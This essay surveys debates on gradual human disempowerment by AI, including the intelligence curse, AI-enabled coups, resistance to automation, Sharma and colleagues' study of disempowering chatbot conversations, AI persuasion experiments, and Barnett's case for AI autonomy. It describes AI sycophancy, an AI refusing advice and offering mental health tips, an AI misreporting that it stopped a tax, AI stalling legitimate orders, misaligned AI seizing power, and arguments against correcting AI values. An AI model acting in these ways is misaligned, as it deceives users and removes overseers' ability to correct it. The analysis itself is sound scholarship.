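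Davidson also tried to tell the story with alignment solved. In this version, companies know how to make truthful AI, but none offer it because it embarrasses them and customers prefer flattery. Eventually the companies' own staff have no honest AI to warn them. He found this more convincing than he had expected, but did not consider it a major threat. He argued that customers would still demand truth wherever they could check it, and that employees would have strong reasons to keep an honest system for themselves.

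### Aligned to whom?

Much of the exchange depends on what "aligned" means. Kulveit uses it for AI that does what its developer wants and approves of, and resolves conflicts between those wants without egregious mistakes. He thinks everyone could lose influence even if all AI were aligned in this sense. He would agree with Davidson if the word meant something much stronger, such as doing what humanity as a whole would want after ideal reflection. Davidson disagrees even on the weaker meaning. He would worry much less about gradual disempowerment than about AI that seeks power if AI resolved conflicting wishes as well as a fairly competent person.

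But a developer or user is often an institution. Suppose the US government runs on AI. Kulveit argues that its systems could be aligned to the president personally, which would turn a republic into a dictatorship, and that both the state and its citizens would fight this. Or the systems could be aligned to the government as an institution, in which case they would protect its budget, its secrets and its standing against other states, and the people in office would merely approve what the systems had decided. Safeguards against the first outcome could help bring about the second, because an AI that no individual can redirect would stop an honest minister from changing course as well as a would-be dictator from taking control.

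Kulveit thinks that institutions already control their leaders more than Davidson assumes, and that a chief executive or prime minister often serves the organisation in return for money and status. Another participant in the debate imagines asking an AI whether society is on a path to disempowerment. The AI says yes, and that only a massive reform of government would help. It apologises that it cannot advise on destabilising the government, which would be illegal, and offers mental health tips instead.

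Davidson asked why a government's AI would be aligned to the state rather than to the people who run it, since they would surely see the problem coming and change the AI's goals. Davidson also asked why an AI that did serve the state would not pursue the state's official purpose of protecting its people. Both questions assume that someone sets the goals deliberately. A defender of the paper suggested that the goals could instead result from conflict among officials. In this scenario, some officials want the AI to promote world peace, others want it to put domestic interests first, and rival factions keep editing its instructions. The AI ends up promoting the growth of one part of the state, which nobody had proposed as the goal.

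As a remedy, Kulveit and colleagues propose AI delegates that would argue for people's interests and keep up with automated institutions. Critics of the paper expect people to have such delegates anyway. An AI loyal to a citizen could tell her when the government's AI is working against her, but it might not be able to do anything about it, since the government's AI would not take orders from her.

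### The king's revenue

Kulveit's favourite example of formal power without real power is the British monarchy. Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, descends from offices that have collected customs since about the thirteenth century. At first the king had a large say in what these offices collected, and he could spend the money. Officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but he now has practically no say in what they collect or how the government spends it. Kulveit expects something similar to happen to people whose AI systems earn and govern on their behalf.

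The obvious objection is that kings lost power through force or the fear of it. Charles I defied Parliament and was executed. James II also defied Parliament and was replaced by a king who accepted tighter limits. The American colonies broke away by force, and the French executed Louis XVI. In this account, British kings gave up most of their remaining powers peacefully only after seeing what happened to rulers who resisted. If AI followed the same course, it would first conquer some countries and others would then surrender without a fight, which looks much more like an AI takeover than gradual disempowerment.

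The commenter who raised this objection thought culture had also played a part, though a smaller one. Aristocrats read Voltaire and other writers who argued against their privileges, and some were sincerely persuaded. AI systems that produced the most entertaining books and films could perhaps persuade people to give up power in the same way. But the French court put up with Voltaire because it could not find anyone as witty on its own side. If AI makes witty writing easy to produce, people who want to stay in charge can have as much of it as their opponents.

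The monarchy does show that an office can keep its name, ceremonies and legal authority after losing its power, so a president's continued ability to sign orders would prove little. But kings lost their power to parliaments, ministers and voters, who are all people, so the example doesn't show that power can leave human hands altogether. It therefore fits Davidson's expectation that some people will remain in control at least as well as it fits Kulveit's.

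### How power could become concentrated

A few people could end up with most of the power without trying to seize it. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) think that states and companies look after ordinary people because they need people's work and taxes or fear their votes and revolts. If AI does the work, that fear would be the only reason left. Parents may still want human teachers for their children, for example, but the state would no longer gain future taxpayers by paying for schools. Drago and Laine call this loss of the incentive to invest in people the intelligence curse.

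The name comes from the resource curse, the tendency of countries with abundant oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with more varied economies. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect. An oil state still has to staff its army and civil service with people and plan for the day the oil runs out, but a state funded by AI might not have to do either.

Drago and Laine's own examples show that the result can vary a great deal. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each received slightly more than $8,000 a year per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had been ruled by the same autocrat since the 1970s. Oman expanded its public services and reduced child mortality from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, the political scientists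 who made this comparison, think that rulers share the money when they believe it will help them survive. Omanis lived far better, but they still could not vote their ruler out. In the terms used for AI, their situation is closer to relative disempowerment, while that of people in Equatorial Guinea is closer to absolute disempowerment.

Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes made up an average of 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the mostly rich OECD countries in 2022, whereas oil provided 75 per cent of Saudi Arabia's revenue and about 30 per cent of Norway's. If AI companies came to provide a share as large as oil does in those two countries, that would be a sign of the intelligence curse. Norway is an awkward comparison, though, because it is a prosperous democracy despite its oil revenue.

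The intelligence curse might not leave people in charge. Drago and Laine expect the powerful actors to be under human control "at least for a while". In one of their milder scenarios, a person's standing depends on whether a relative worked for an AI company at the right time. In the worst, humans go extinct through a slow process that favours the power of AI over human prosperity. They also think some company boards might eventually replace their chief executives with AI. So the same incentives could first concentrate power and later produce the outcome Kulveit and colleagues fear.

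Someone could also seize power deliberately. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group might do this with AI. Coups have always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse to take part. AI soldiers and officials that obey one person would remove this obstacle. Perfect alignment makes this danger worse, because the AI does exactly what the person attempting the coup wants.

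People who used AI to seize power might not keep it. One commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argued that anyone who attempts such a coup makes it very easy for misaligned AI to take power for itself, because the plotters have to trust their AI and can't readily use other people to keep it under control. Gradual disempowerment could make this worse by reducing the need for people. If the economy and the army still needed them, even a badly misaligned AI might have to keep them alive and reasonably cooperative.

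Power is already unequal, but much less so than in these scenarios. Hadshar (2025), in *Extreme power concentration*, notes that the three richest men are worth over $1 trillion and that almost 6 billion people live in countries without free and fair elections. Yet no country has more than a quarter of the world's income, and no company has as much as 1 per cent. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, she described a future United States in which elections continue and voters choose whoever offers them the most, while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and where money is invested, and shape what people believe. Voters accept this because they are getting richer.

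Voters might find this hard to distinguish from the efficient, AI-run state in which nobody has real influence, and whether the oligarchs planned it would matter little to them. Hadshar acknowledges in *New 80k problem profile* that researchers do not yet understand how much deliberate power grabs, gradual disempowerment and the intelligence curse would each contribute to extreme concentration. The cause matters for prevention, because laws against coups would do little about a shift in who pays for the state. Rules that spread power more widely are also fragile if, as 80,000 Hours warns, people in authority can remove them when they become inconvenient.

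### Who can still overrule the AI?

Suppose a finance minister tells the tax agency's AI to stop collecting a tax that brings in a lot of money. Davidson would expect an aligned AI to warn her about the cost and then stop. Kulveit would expect the AI to refer the order to lawyers, committees and other AI systems, so that it is never carried out even though she has every legal right to give it. An AI that claimed to have stopped but went on collecting would be misaligned in the ordinary sense.

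Researchers could look at whose orders still work, and the most informative orders are those that would leave the institution poorer or weaker. Counting how often officials overrule AI would not be enough, since officials who agree with its advice have no reason to refuse it. For example, if the president can stop a tax but parliament and the courts cannot, power has become concentrated. If neither the president nor anyone else can stop it, elites have lost power too, which Davidson did not expect.

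## The case that societies would notice, resist and reverse the loss

In most accounts of gradual disempowerment, people who lose their influence, such as workers replaced by AI, do very little about it. Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences, who wrote *Why do we need social singularity?*, finds this hard to believe. Disruptive technologies have repeatedly provoked organised resistance, and he expects AI to do the same. Some countries might then restrict AI, others might slide into open conflict, and in a few, people might lose influence much as Kulveit and colleagues predict.

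His main complaint is that Kulveit and colleagues, like Kasirzadeh, count only the feedback that makes matters worse, such as lobbying by companies that AI has made rich. But feedback can also work against a change. If layoffs anger enough voters, political parties may compete to promise limits on AI, which may slow the layoffs. The complaint is slightly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do discuss corrections such as redistribution, though mostly to explain how these could move the problem elsewhere. They say much less about unions and protest movements, and largely assume that AI-equipped security forces could contain a revolution.

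People also act on what they expect. If customers believe that a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money, and even a sound bank can fail as a result. Jedlička thinks beliefs about AI could matter in the same way. After a round of layoffs, whether the public blames AI may matter more than whether AI caused them. He uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which the expectation of extremely advanced AI causes enough upheaval to change how people develop and use it. A warning about disempowerment could then help prevent it. Expectations can also help bring it about, as when students stop training as bookkeepers because they think AI will take the jobs.

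AI would have defenders as well as opponents. Jedlička imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists" whose jobs and investments depend on the industry, and some people may defend AI out of affection. He cites an experiment by Nozawa and colleagues in which children formed strong bonds with robots within days, although the robots could not speak, and turned to them for comfort while their mothers were away. Adults who grew up with such companions might oppose restrictions on them, or they might rebel against machines that had always told them what to do. Jedlička is more confident that there will be a conflict than he is about who would win it.

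### What earlier resistance achieved

Jedlička's oldest examples are English. In 1811 and 1812, Luddite textile workers broke machines that threatened their trades, and in the Swing Riots, which began in 1830, farm workers destroyed threshing machines. He concedes that the direct impact was often short-lived. Parliament made breaking textile machinery a capital crime, soldiers suppressed the Luddites, and the industry kept mechanising. The Swing rioters had somewhat more success, since some farmers raised wages and stopped using their threshing machines for a time, but the courts transported hundreds of rioters to Australia.

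American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and won an agreement that barred studios from treating AI as a writer or forcing writers to use it. Writers could still use AI if the studio agreed, and the two sides left open whether studios could train AI on existing scripts.

The writers had leverage because studios could not get good scripts anywhere else. If AI had been able to write them, the studios could have waited out the strike. Factories likewise still needed workers after the Luddites lost, so over the next century later generations could strike for higher pay and shorter hours. These cases are good evidence that people resist, but weaker evidence that resistance would succeed against machines that can do nearly everything.

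Jedlička replies, in effect, that the people who lose their jobs this time will often be skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise. This seems right, since lawyers who have lost their jobs to AI can still draft petitions, run campaigns and stand for office. But they can't bring a law firm to a halt by staying at home. If resistance depends on withholding work, it has the best chance of succeeding while AI has replaced only some people. Jedlička lists protests so far, including hunger strikes, attempts to corrupt AI training data, and union bargaining, but acknowledges that they are too small to halt the spread of AI.

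Resistance might also succeed in some countries and fail in others. The European Union has stricter AI laws than the United States and a longer tradition of protecting workers, so Jedlička thinks it may absorb job losses with less social tension. He expects the Chinese Communist Party to control the spread of AI closely, whereas the United States has relied largely on voluntary measures. These differences make it less likely that people everywhere would lose influence at once, and a country that kept its people in charge could be an example for others. But Critch's story about banks and regulators suggests that strict countries could fall behind and relax their rules. Tight control by a ruling party might also slow automation without giving ordinary citizens any more influence.

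Jedlička presents his mechanisms as ways the future could branch, but doesn't estimate how likely each branch is. He accepts that events might follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest erupts without warning, and that a failed uprising could strengthen the existing order for decades. This makes his view hard to test, since ten years without unrest would be consistent with it. His argument is useful mainly as a reason to be less confident in a smooth decline, but someone who gave that decline a one-in-five chance could accept nearly all of the argument.

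### Whether slow change leaves enough time

Davidson thinks the slowness of the process is a reason for optimism. By the time a coup or an AI takeover became obvious, it might be too late to stop, and powerful people or machines would be fighting back. If people lose influence gradually, they can study the problem as it develops and respond far more effectively than they could today. They could also use AI to help, provided it was not sabotaging their efforts. If everyone were losing even the basics of life, they would all have an enormous incentive to act. Davidson concludes that much of the work on gradual disempowerment can wait.

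An incentive is of little use without the means to act on it, though, and the hammer company's owners would lack those means. Jedlička's real example, fossil fuels, fits this worry better than it fits his own conclusion. Their long-term harm became clear only after whole economies depended on them. Countries can still reduce their use, but doing so is slow and expensive, even though they can at least understand what they are trying to change.

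In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that societies will have much more time to respond to AI than many AI researchers think. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool that people can and should keep under control, without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They also apply the word to electricity and the internet, so it does not imply that AI is unimportant.

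*AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes between inventing a method, building a useful product with it, and getting people to adopt the product and change how they work. In slides with the same title, Narayanan illustrates the stages with software. Language models came first, then code editors that used them, and then people who made simple apps with those editors. He expects the larger effects to take decades, because something slows progress at every stage. A hospital, for instance, could buy a diagnostic system in a week but might need years to test it, retrain its staff and settle who is liable for mistakes.

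A critical reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, quotes figures from the 2025 essay showing that about 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI, but that it was involved in only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. According to the reply, Kapoor and Narayanan expect people to supervise AI in place of the work it takes over, with control making up a growing part of most jobs. But the hammer company's directors supervise AI too, so someone could have a job in AI control and no influence over what the AI does.

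Kapoor and Narayanan repeated the argument about jobs in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who agreed with them about the economy. Thompson pointed out that American growth was average, unemployment was below 5 per cent, and some jobs that had seemed vulnerable to AI were growing and paying more. Kapoor and Narayanan added that slow adoption offers little protection against deliberate misuse, because an attacker can cause harm without first reorganising a company.

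The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that people would take decades to trust advanced AI enough to use it. AI capabilities have improved quickly. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 464* on the Remote Labor Index, which tests whether AI systems can complete entire freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The best system succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects in October 2025 and 16.1 per cent in July 2026, though it still failed on about five in six.

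Kapoor and Narayanan could accept these results, since they expect AI capabilities to advance well before they are widely used. But that delay might be unusually short in freelance work, because a client who hires a designer for one project can try an AI on the next without restructuring a department. Slow adoption may therefore protect employees of large organisations for much longer than it protects freelancers.

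Even if adoption takes decades, people could still lose their influence in that time, because Kulveit and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on the process being fast. More time helps only if institutions use it to keep people in a position to change things. Institutions might equally use it to adapt to needing people less, by closing training programmes and not replacing experts who retire.

### Signs that people would notice

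Noticing harms from AI can be hard, even for specialists. In a September 2025 guide on their site AI as Normal Technology, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the harms from AI companions and from sycophancy (AI flattering and agreeing with its users) surprised most observers.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for such harms in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, and another, Raymond Douglas, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. They treated a conversation as disempowering if it gave users false beliefs, led them to judgments about right and wrong that weren't really their own, or got them to act against their values. Transcripts seldom show what someone values, so they mainly measured the potential for these harms. One AI model filtered out irrelevant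 conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might seriously distort someone's beliefs, made up 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with a hundred million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases daily. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of harm, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software. In some of the relationship conversations, users asked what to text a romantic interest, sent whatever Claude wrote, and came back for the next message.

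Sharma and colleagues found that when users rated Claude's answers, conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm got a higher share of thumbs up than the average conversation. The same was true when there were signs that a user had actually come to believe something false. These users had sometimes ended relationships or cancelled subscriptions because of the belief, and most went on believing it. Ratings fell below average only when users had acted, or made a judgment, against their own values, which they often said they regretted. So users were much worse at recognising that they held a false belief than at recognising that they had sent a message they regretted.

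Companies that train AI on users' ratings might therefore make the problem worse. Sharma and colleagues tested this with a preference model, a program trained to predict which answers people will prefer. Developers use such models to train chatbots. The researchers had Claude write 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, and the preference model chose the best answer to each prompt. Its choices were disempowering about as often as answers picked at random, so the training signal neither rewarded the behaviour much nor corrected it.

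The problem may also be growing. In a separate sample of over 500,000 user-rated conversations, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially from about June 2025. Sharma and colleagues do not know why. Claude may have changed, users may have become more willing to confide in it, or fewer people may have rated ordinary conversations as the answers improved.

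These results have some weaknesses as evidence about society. They come from one company's product, and each conversation appears on its own, so nobody knows what the user did later. The AI's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time, which is a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale. More importantly, believing a flattering chatbot is a different problem from being unable to change what a government does. A person with accurate beliefs could still have no political influence. The study does suggest that users' satisfaction would be a poor warning of harm. It also gives the optimists some support, since people at an AI company looked for the harm, found some and published it.

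### Persuasion and the public argument

Anyone who wants to resist AI has to persuade other people, and AI may be arguing the other side. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI persuaders in four experiments with almost 7,000 people. In the first, British participants rated a political proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI for about 15 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and had paid time to prepare. They moved people about 8 points, and AI moved them about 13.

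The researchers then let 43 of the debaters study the AI that had beaten them, including what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. The debaters made more factual claims afterwards but did not become significantly more persuasive. They matched the AI only when the researchers made it write as slowly and briefly as a person. Normally it replied almost at once with about 300 words, whereas the debaters took a minute and a half to write about 50. AI seems to win by making more claims, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. Participants could barely tell when a persuader was making things up.

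AI could also persuade people to give money. Participants who talked to an AI about Save the Children gave 21 pence more of a £1 bonus than people who had chatted about something else. Professional fundraisers increased donations by 7 pence.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the effect of AI persuasion had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable, and neither was any effect on a new decision about donating. So a single conversation is unlikely to reshape a culture. But people now talk to chatbots often, and a campaign that reached voters just before an election would not need its effect to last for months.

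Both sides of a dispute about AI could use AI to make their case, and cheap persuasion might help small protest groups more than rich companies. Hackenburg and colleagues also raise the possibility that, if everyone relies on a few systems, the companies that supply them could decide which positions the systems will argue for. That would matter a great deal in a debate about whether to restrict those companies. However, the experiments took place under conditions that favoured persuasion, with paid volunteers who gave a stranger their attention for a quarter of an hour. A campaign against AI could also rely on friends, colleagues and union representatives, whom the experiments did not include.

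### Restraint under competition

People might notice the danger and persuade others of it, but still fail to slow down. An early optimistic essay, *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, cited President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety as a clear sign that society would give AI something close to the attention it deserved. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. One reversal does not prove the essay wrong, but it shows that voters can elect a government that removes safeguards an earlier one added.

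By 2026 some of the people closest to the technology were asking for help to slow down. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reproduced a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" in his newsletter. It warns that AI companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. It says that governments, companies and the public may therefore need "the option to buy time", but that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the technical and political tools to slow everyone down together.

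The statement is good evidence that people can notice a danger before it arrives. However, it calls for the ability to slow down, which is far from actually slowing down, and it describes the same obstacle that Kulveit and colleagues do. Davidson expected a few dozen leaders to agree fairly easily, but if the statement is right, they would first need ways to check what their rivals were doing. The statement is also mainly about AI that improves too fast to control. A government could solve that problem and still let well-behaved AI take over most of the work that makes citizens useful to it.

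Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that holding back AI would work for long. Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons have had some success because enriched uranium is hard to obtain. AI has no equivalent, they argue, since its core techniques are widely known and rival states can match the best systems within months. If so, a company or country that paused alone would gain the world a few months at most. They would prefer governments to invest in resilience, meaning many separate defences throughout society, but they complain that governments have been reluctant to do this and that the American federal government has become slow and rigid. Their optimism about adaptation therefore depends on institutions that they themselves describe as slow to change.

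Kapoor and Narayanan also think that a restriction needs a stronger justification if it aims at harms that have not happened yet or burdens people who are not directly responsible for them. A law requiring companies to keep human staff who understood the business would probably do both, so the two would presumably want good evidence of harm first. That rule is sensible for most dangers. But the screenwriters got their terms while the studios still needed them, and workers who waited for proof that AI could replace them would have less leverage, because their employers would have the same proof.

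## The case that a peaceful transfer of control need not be a catastrophe

Most people who write about disempowerment assume it would be bad, whether they expect it or think societies would prevent it. Matthew Barnett, who wants AI development to go faster, thinks a peaceful version could be good because the AIs that gained power might matter as much as people do. Davidson also questions the assumption, but his argument applies only to AI that wants what people want, which he thinks could make better decisions than people do. Barnett's AIs may have aims that nobody chose for them, so the two arguments need separate answers.

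### Barnett and the aristocrats

Barnett (2025), in *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*, distinguishes peaceful from violent disempowerment. In the peaceful kind, people lose most of their share of the world's wealth, prestige and decisions, but they keep their rights and may live very well. He does not call it peaceful if AIs steal people's wealth or heat the atmosphere until nobody can survive. He therefore defends only relative disempowerment, and someone who expects absolute disempowerment could accept his moral argument and still be afraid.

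Barnett's main comparison is with the landowning aristocracy, which dominated almost every society before the Industrial Revolution and had at most a minor role one or two centuries later. Many aristocrats still prospered, because most of the new wealth did not come at their expense and some of them invested in industry. Barnett made this comparison in a reply to Kulveit and colleagues within hours of their announcement of *Gradual Disempowerment*. He added that most people were not aristocrats, that industrial growth left them much better off, and that an impartial observer would count their gains too.

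However, the people who displaced the aristocrats had much the same needs. Mill owners and factory workers also wanted bread, clean water and housing, so an economy that served them still produced what the aristocrats needed. AIs need chips and electricity, so an economy that served them could let farms and waterworks decay.

Barnett expects the law to protect people after control passes to AIs. Individuals today are far weaker than the rest of humanity combined, yet they don't live in constant fear, because courts and police protect them. In a world run largely by AIs, people could own land and shares and live as retirees do. Another participant in the discussion asked whether chimpanzees could have set up a legal mechanism to keep humans out of their habitat.

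The economist Robin Hanson, a former AI researcher, takes a position closer to Barnett's. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, he argues that trade, contracts and law keep the peace between strangers who understand each other's language and know what behaviour to expect, even if they share few values. But he also mentions that when cars replaced horses, most horses could not earn enough to pay for their upkeep. People have an advantage over horses and chimpanzees because they start out owning the property and writing the laws. They would keep that advantage only while whoever enforced those laws had a reason to respect them.

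It is also unclear how AIs would come to own much. Lukas Finnveden, who co-wrote *AI-enabled coups* with Davidson, pointed out that other people overtook the aristocrats by earning wages. But AIs are so easy to copy that competition would push their wages down to the cost of running them, and most people would rather use an obedient AI than pay an independent one. Barnett replied that developers might create independent AIs by accident, or that an AI might keep operating independently after the billionaire it served died. He also thought AIs could earn more than their running costs while they were scarce. If Finnveden is right, people would keep most of the wealth, and the AIs would be an enormous working class with almost no property.

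### Whether the successors' lives would matter

Barnett's moral argument rests on the principle that we should not treat a mind differently because of what it is made of. We let children grow up, acquire rights and become powerful, even though they may not share their parents' aims. He asks us to imagine parents who own their children and have them genetically engineered to serve them. The law protects these children from abuse, but if one develops a harmless wish, such as collecting paperclips, her parents may rewrite her preferences. Most people would find this horrifying, and Barnett thinks that much AI alignment research has the same aim.

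The philosophers Schwitzgebel and Garza, in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, give a more careful version of the principle. If one being deserves more moral consideration than another, some relevant difference between them must explain why. An AI with every morally relevant feature of a human would therefore deserve the same consideration as a human. The argument does not show that the AIs people build will have those features.

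AIs might differ in the most important respect, by having no experiences. In 2004 Bostrom imagined a productive economy without conscious beings, and in *Superintelligence* (2014) he called such a society "a Disneyland with no children". If AIs of this kind took over, Barnett's comparison would fail, because nobody would gain what people lost.

Barnett thinks it unlikely that AIs would lack consciousness. Consciousness seems to be widespread among animals, which suggests that it is useful, so AIs that perceive and plan might well have it too. But a machine can use a different method to do what an animal does, as an aeroplane flies without feathers. Barnett also leans towards the view that what matters is whether a being gets what it prefers, in which case an AI's preferences could count even if it felt nothing. This avoids the problem only for readers who share that view, and many would say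 that a preference nobody feels has no moral importance.

Hanson thinks people could easily get conscious successors. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, the game designer Frank Lantz paraphrases a conversation in which the AI researcher Katja Grace worries about a future process that experiences nothing and just tries to make a number go up. Hanson suggests that customers who care about this will buy AIs that seem conscious, and that the easiest way to make an AI seem conscious may be to make it so. Grace doubts that customers will think that far ahead, and suspects that some would prefer a cook or chauffeur without experiences. Customers also can't tell a conscious AI from a good imitation, so the imitation would sell just as well. Hanson himself says that nobody will ever see physical proof of consciousness.

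The stakes are high for total utilitarians, who judge a future by its total well-being. In a 2024 entry in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, Barnett observed that they generally favour large populations and that AI could greatly increase the number of minds. Suppose ten billion people have lives worth 100 units each, or 1,000 billion units in all. A trillion AIs with lives worth only 5 units each would have 5,000 billion. With only a one-in-five chance that the AIs had any well-being, their expected total would still equal the people's. Someone who cares about average well-being, or mainly about people who are already alive, would not accept trading the people for the AIs. Barnett's argument doesn't require that trade, since people survive in his peaceful scenario and any well-being the AIs have is added to theirs.

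Barnett's conclusion requires that the welfare of AIs counts, that there is a good deal of it, and that being human gives nobody a stronger claim to the future. His opponents can accept that AIs might count and still doubt that these AIs would have good lives, or give some extra weight to their own species, as people do to their families. Accepting that AIs count also does not settle how much power they should have. Bostrom and Carl Shulman think that if AIs have moral status and political rights, people will need to work out terms for living together with them.

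### Davidson and better decisions

Davidson objects that Kulveit and colleagues treat handing decisions to AI as bad in itself. He says that people are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and that an aligned AI could be much better in all these ways. Suppose a city's residents want cheaper homes and less traffic, but every councillor blocks building in his own district, and after ten years the city has neither. An aligned AI might find a plan that provides both. The residents would make fewer decisions but get more of what they wanted, which Davidson thinks is what matters. He therefore argues that not handing over control could be a grave mistake if there were strong evidence that the AI was deeply aligned.

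If the residents can dismiss the AI or give it new instructions that it will follow, they have kept their influence, and Davidson has described good administration rather than disempowerment. Voters already leave interest rates to central banks and verdicts to judges, but parliaments can change the laws under which both work. The argument becomes controversial when people cannot take back control of the decisions, or could do so only by accepting enormous losses.

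Davidson compares human control of a world with advanced AI to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. The comparison is fair about competence, but a child has protections that people would lack if they handed control to AI permanently. Because a ten-year-old is poor at judging which adults to trust, other adults supervise her guardians and can remove them. She also takes over her own affairs when she grows up. People would have to choose their own guardian, with no one else to supervise or remove it, and they would never regain control.

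People would have to be confident that the AI had the right values before they gave up the power to correct it. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears* (Quillette, 2023), Hanson argues that companies can check an AI's values. Ordinary use constantly reveals them, and developers can also test the AI in unusual situations. When an AI misbehaves, the company and its customers suffer most of the harm, so both have good reason to keep testing.

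That works best when somebody can recognise the mistake. A shop will soon notice if an AI orders too much stock, but the chatbot users studied by Sharma and colleagues were often happiest with the conversations most likely to mislead them. It is also hard to test how an AI would behave if nobody could overrule it, because somebody can overrule it during every test. If an AI collected taxes honestly for ten years, that would be encouraging, but corrupt officials sometimes have long honest careers before they get the chance to steal.

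The philosopher Adam Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, says that one form of disempowerment is living in a world too complex for people to understand or shape. Davidson could answer that truthful AI would explain whatever people needed to know. But people would then be using the AI's explanations to decide whether to rely on it, which is reasonable only if they have independent evidence that it is truthful.

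It is also difficult to apply Davidson's and Barnett's arguments at full strength to the same AIs. In *Against Willing Servitude*, Bales argues that creating AIs who want to be servants would impair their autonomy if they matter morally, which is a reason not to create them, though other reasons could outweigh it. Schwitzgebel and Garza similarly worry that people will be tempted to build AI with human-level moral status that cheerfully sacrifices itself for its creators. If AIs don't matter morally, making them serve doesn't wrong them, but then Barnett's successors add nothing of value. If they do matter, Barnett's case is much stronger, but the aligned AIs that Davidson wants to put in charge look uncomfortably like the engineered children.

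### Being served and being able to object

Omanis lived well under an autocrat who shared the oil money, but they could not vote him out. If an AI government did even better, and provided exactly the schools, hospitals and parks that its citizens would have voted for, it is unclear whether they would have lost anything.

Being able to object is valuable partly because governments make mistakes, and the people who suffer from them are often the first to know. This reason would largely disappear if the AI really did make fewer mistakes and listened to complaints. Some people think self-government also matters in itself. Between two societies with the same laws and standard of living, they would prefer the one whose citizens made the laws, even if they would give up some self-government for a cure for cancer. Davidson's argument is strongest for someone who cares only about results. Kulveit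 and colleagues object even to relative disempowerment, so they seem to have to believe either that self-government has value in itself or that people would eventually have used their power to create something better.

Barnett's own work partly supports his critics. In *AI welfare vs. AI rights*, he argues that protecting AIs from harm would not be enough. Like human adults, they would need liberty, secured by rights that let them speak up for themselves and pursue their own interests. If so, it is hard to see why comfortable protection should be enough for humans.

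Barnett can reply that people in his peaceful scenario keep these rights, and that no individual controls the future today anyway. One voter in India has almost no influence, but India's roughly one billion voters can together replace their government. If AIs held nearly all the power, each person might be as free as before to choose a job, a spouse or a religion, but people together could no longer change the laws governing those choices. Whether that is a serious loss depends partly on whether humanity needs to govern itself or only to be treated fairly as a minority in a larger society. Many human minorities live well on such terms, though they usually have more votes and differ less from their neighbours than humans would among AIs.

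### Descendants with different values

Human values have changed a great deal without AI. In the other conversation that Lantz paraphrases, with the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, Hanson lists changes that would have upset people in the ancient world. We have stopped worshipping their gods, we talk back to authority, and we care more about romance and less about duty to family. He expects our human descendants to become just as strange to us. On this argument, it is unclear why strange descendants would be worse if they were AIs.

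In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), Hanson argues that AIs are literally our descendants. People inherit much of their behaviour through culture, and developers are passing that culture on to AIs, including friendship, art, law and democracy. He compares fear of AI with a proposal to keep everyone on Earth in case people who settle in space grow richer and more numerous. Before anyone leaves, he argues, the future settlers and those who would stay are equally our descendants, so favouring either group makes no sense. Hanson also says that natural selection favours instincts to support one's descendants, even very different ones. That may explain why parents love their children, but it doesn't give anyone a duty to love whatever succeeds humanity.

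Mowshowitz thinks human change has stayed within limits. He would be mostly content with a galaxy full of people with the values of China in 2000 BC, because biological humans seem to adapt to their circumstances in ways he can broadly accept. AIs might not stay within those limits. But Hanson expects them to inherit our concerns, down to whether *Star Trek* is better than *Star Wars*, because AIs that act as if they share our values make better products.

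In *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks Hanson infers too quickly that AIs that fit into human jobs will have human-like values. He finds the point about human change more interesting, but does not think it supports Hanson's conclusion. If future people would create a world that we would find worthless even after careful reflection, that seems to be a reason to influence their values more rather than to worry less about AI.

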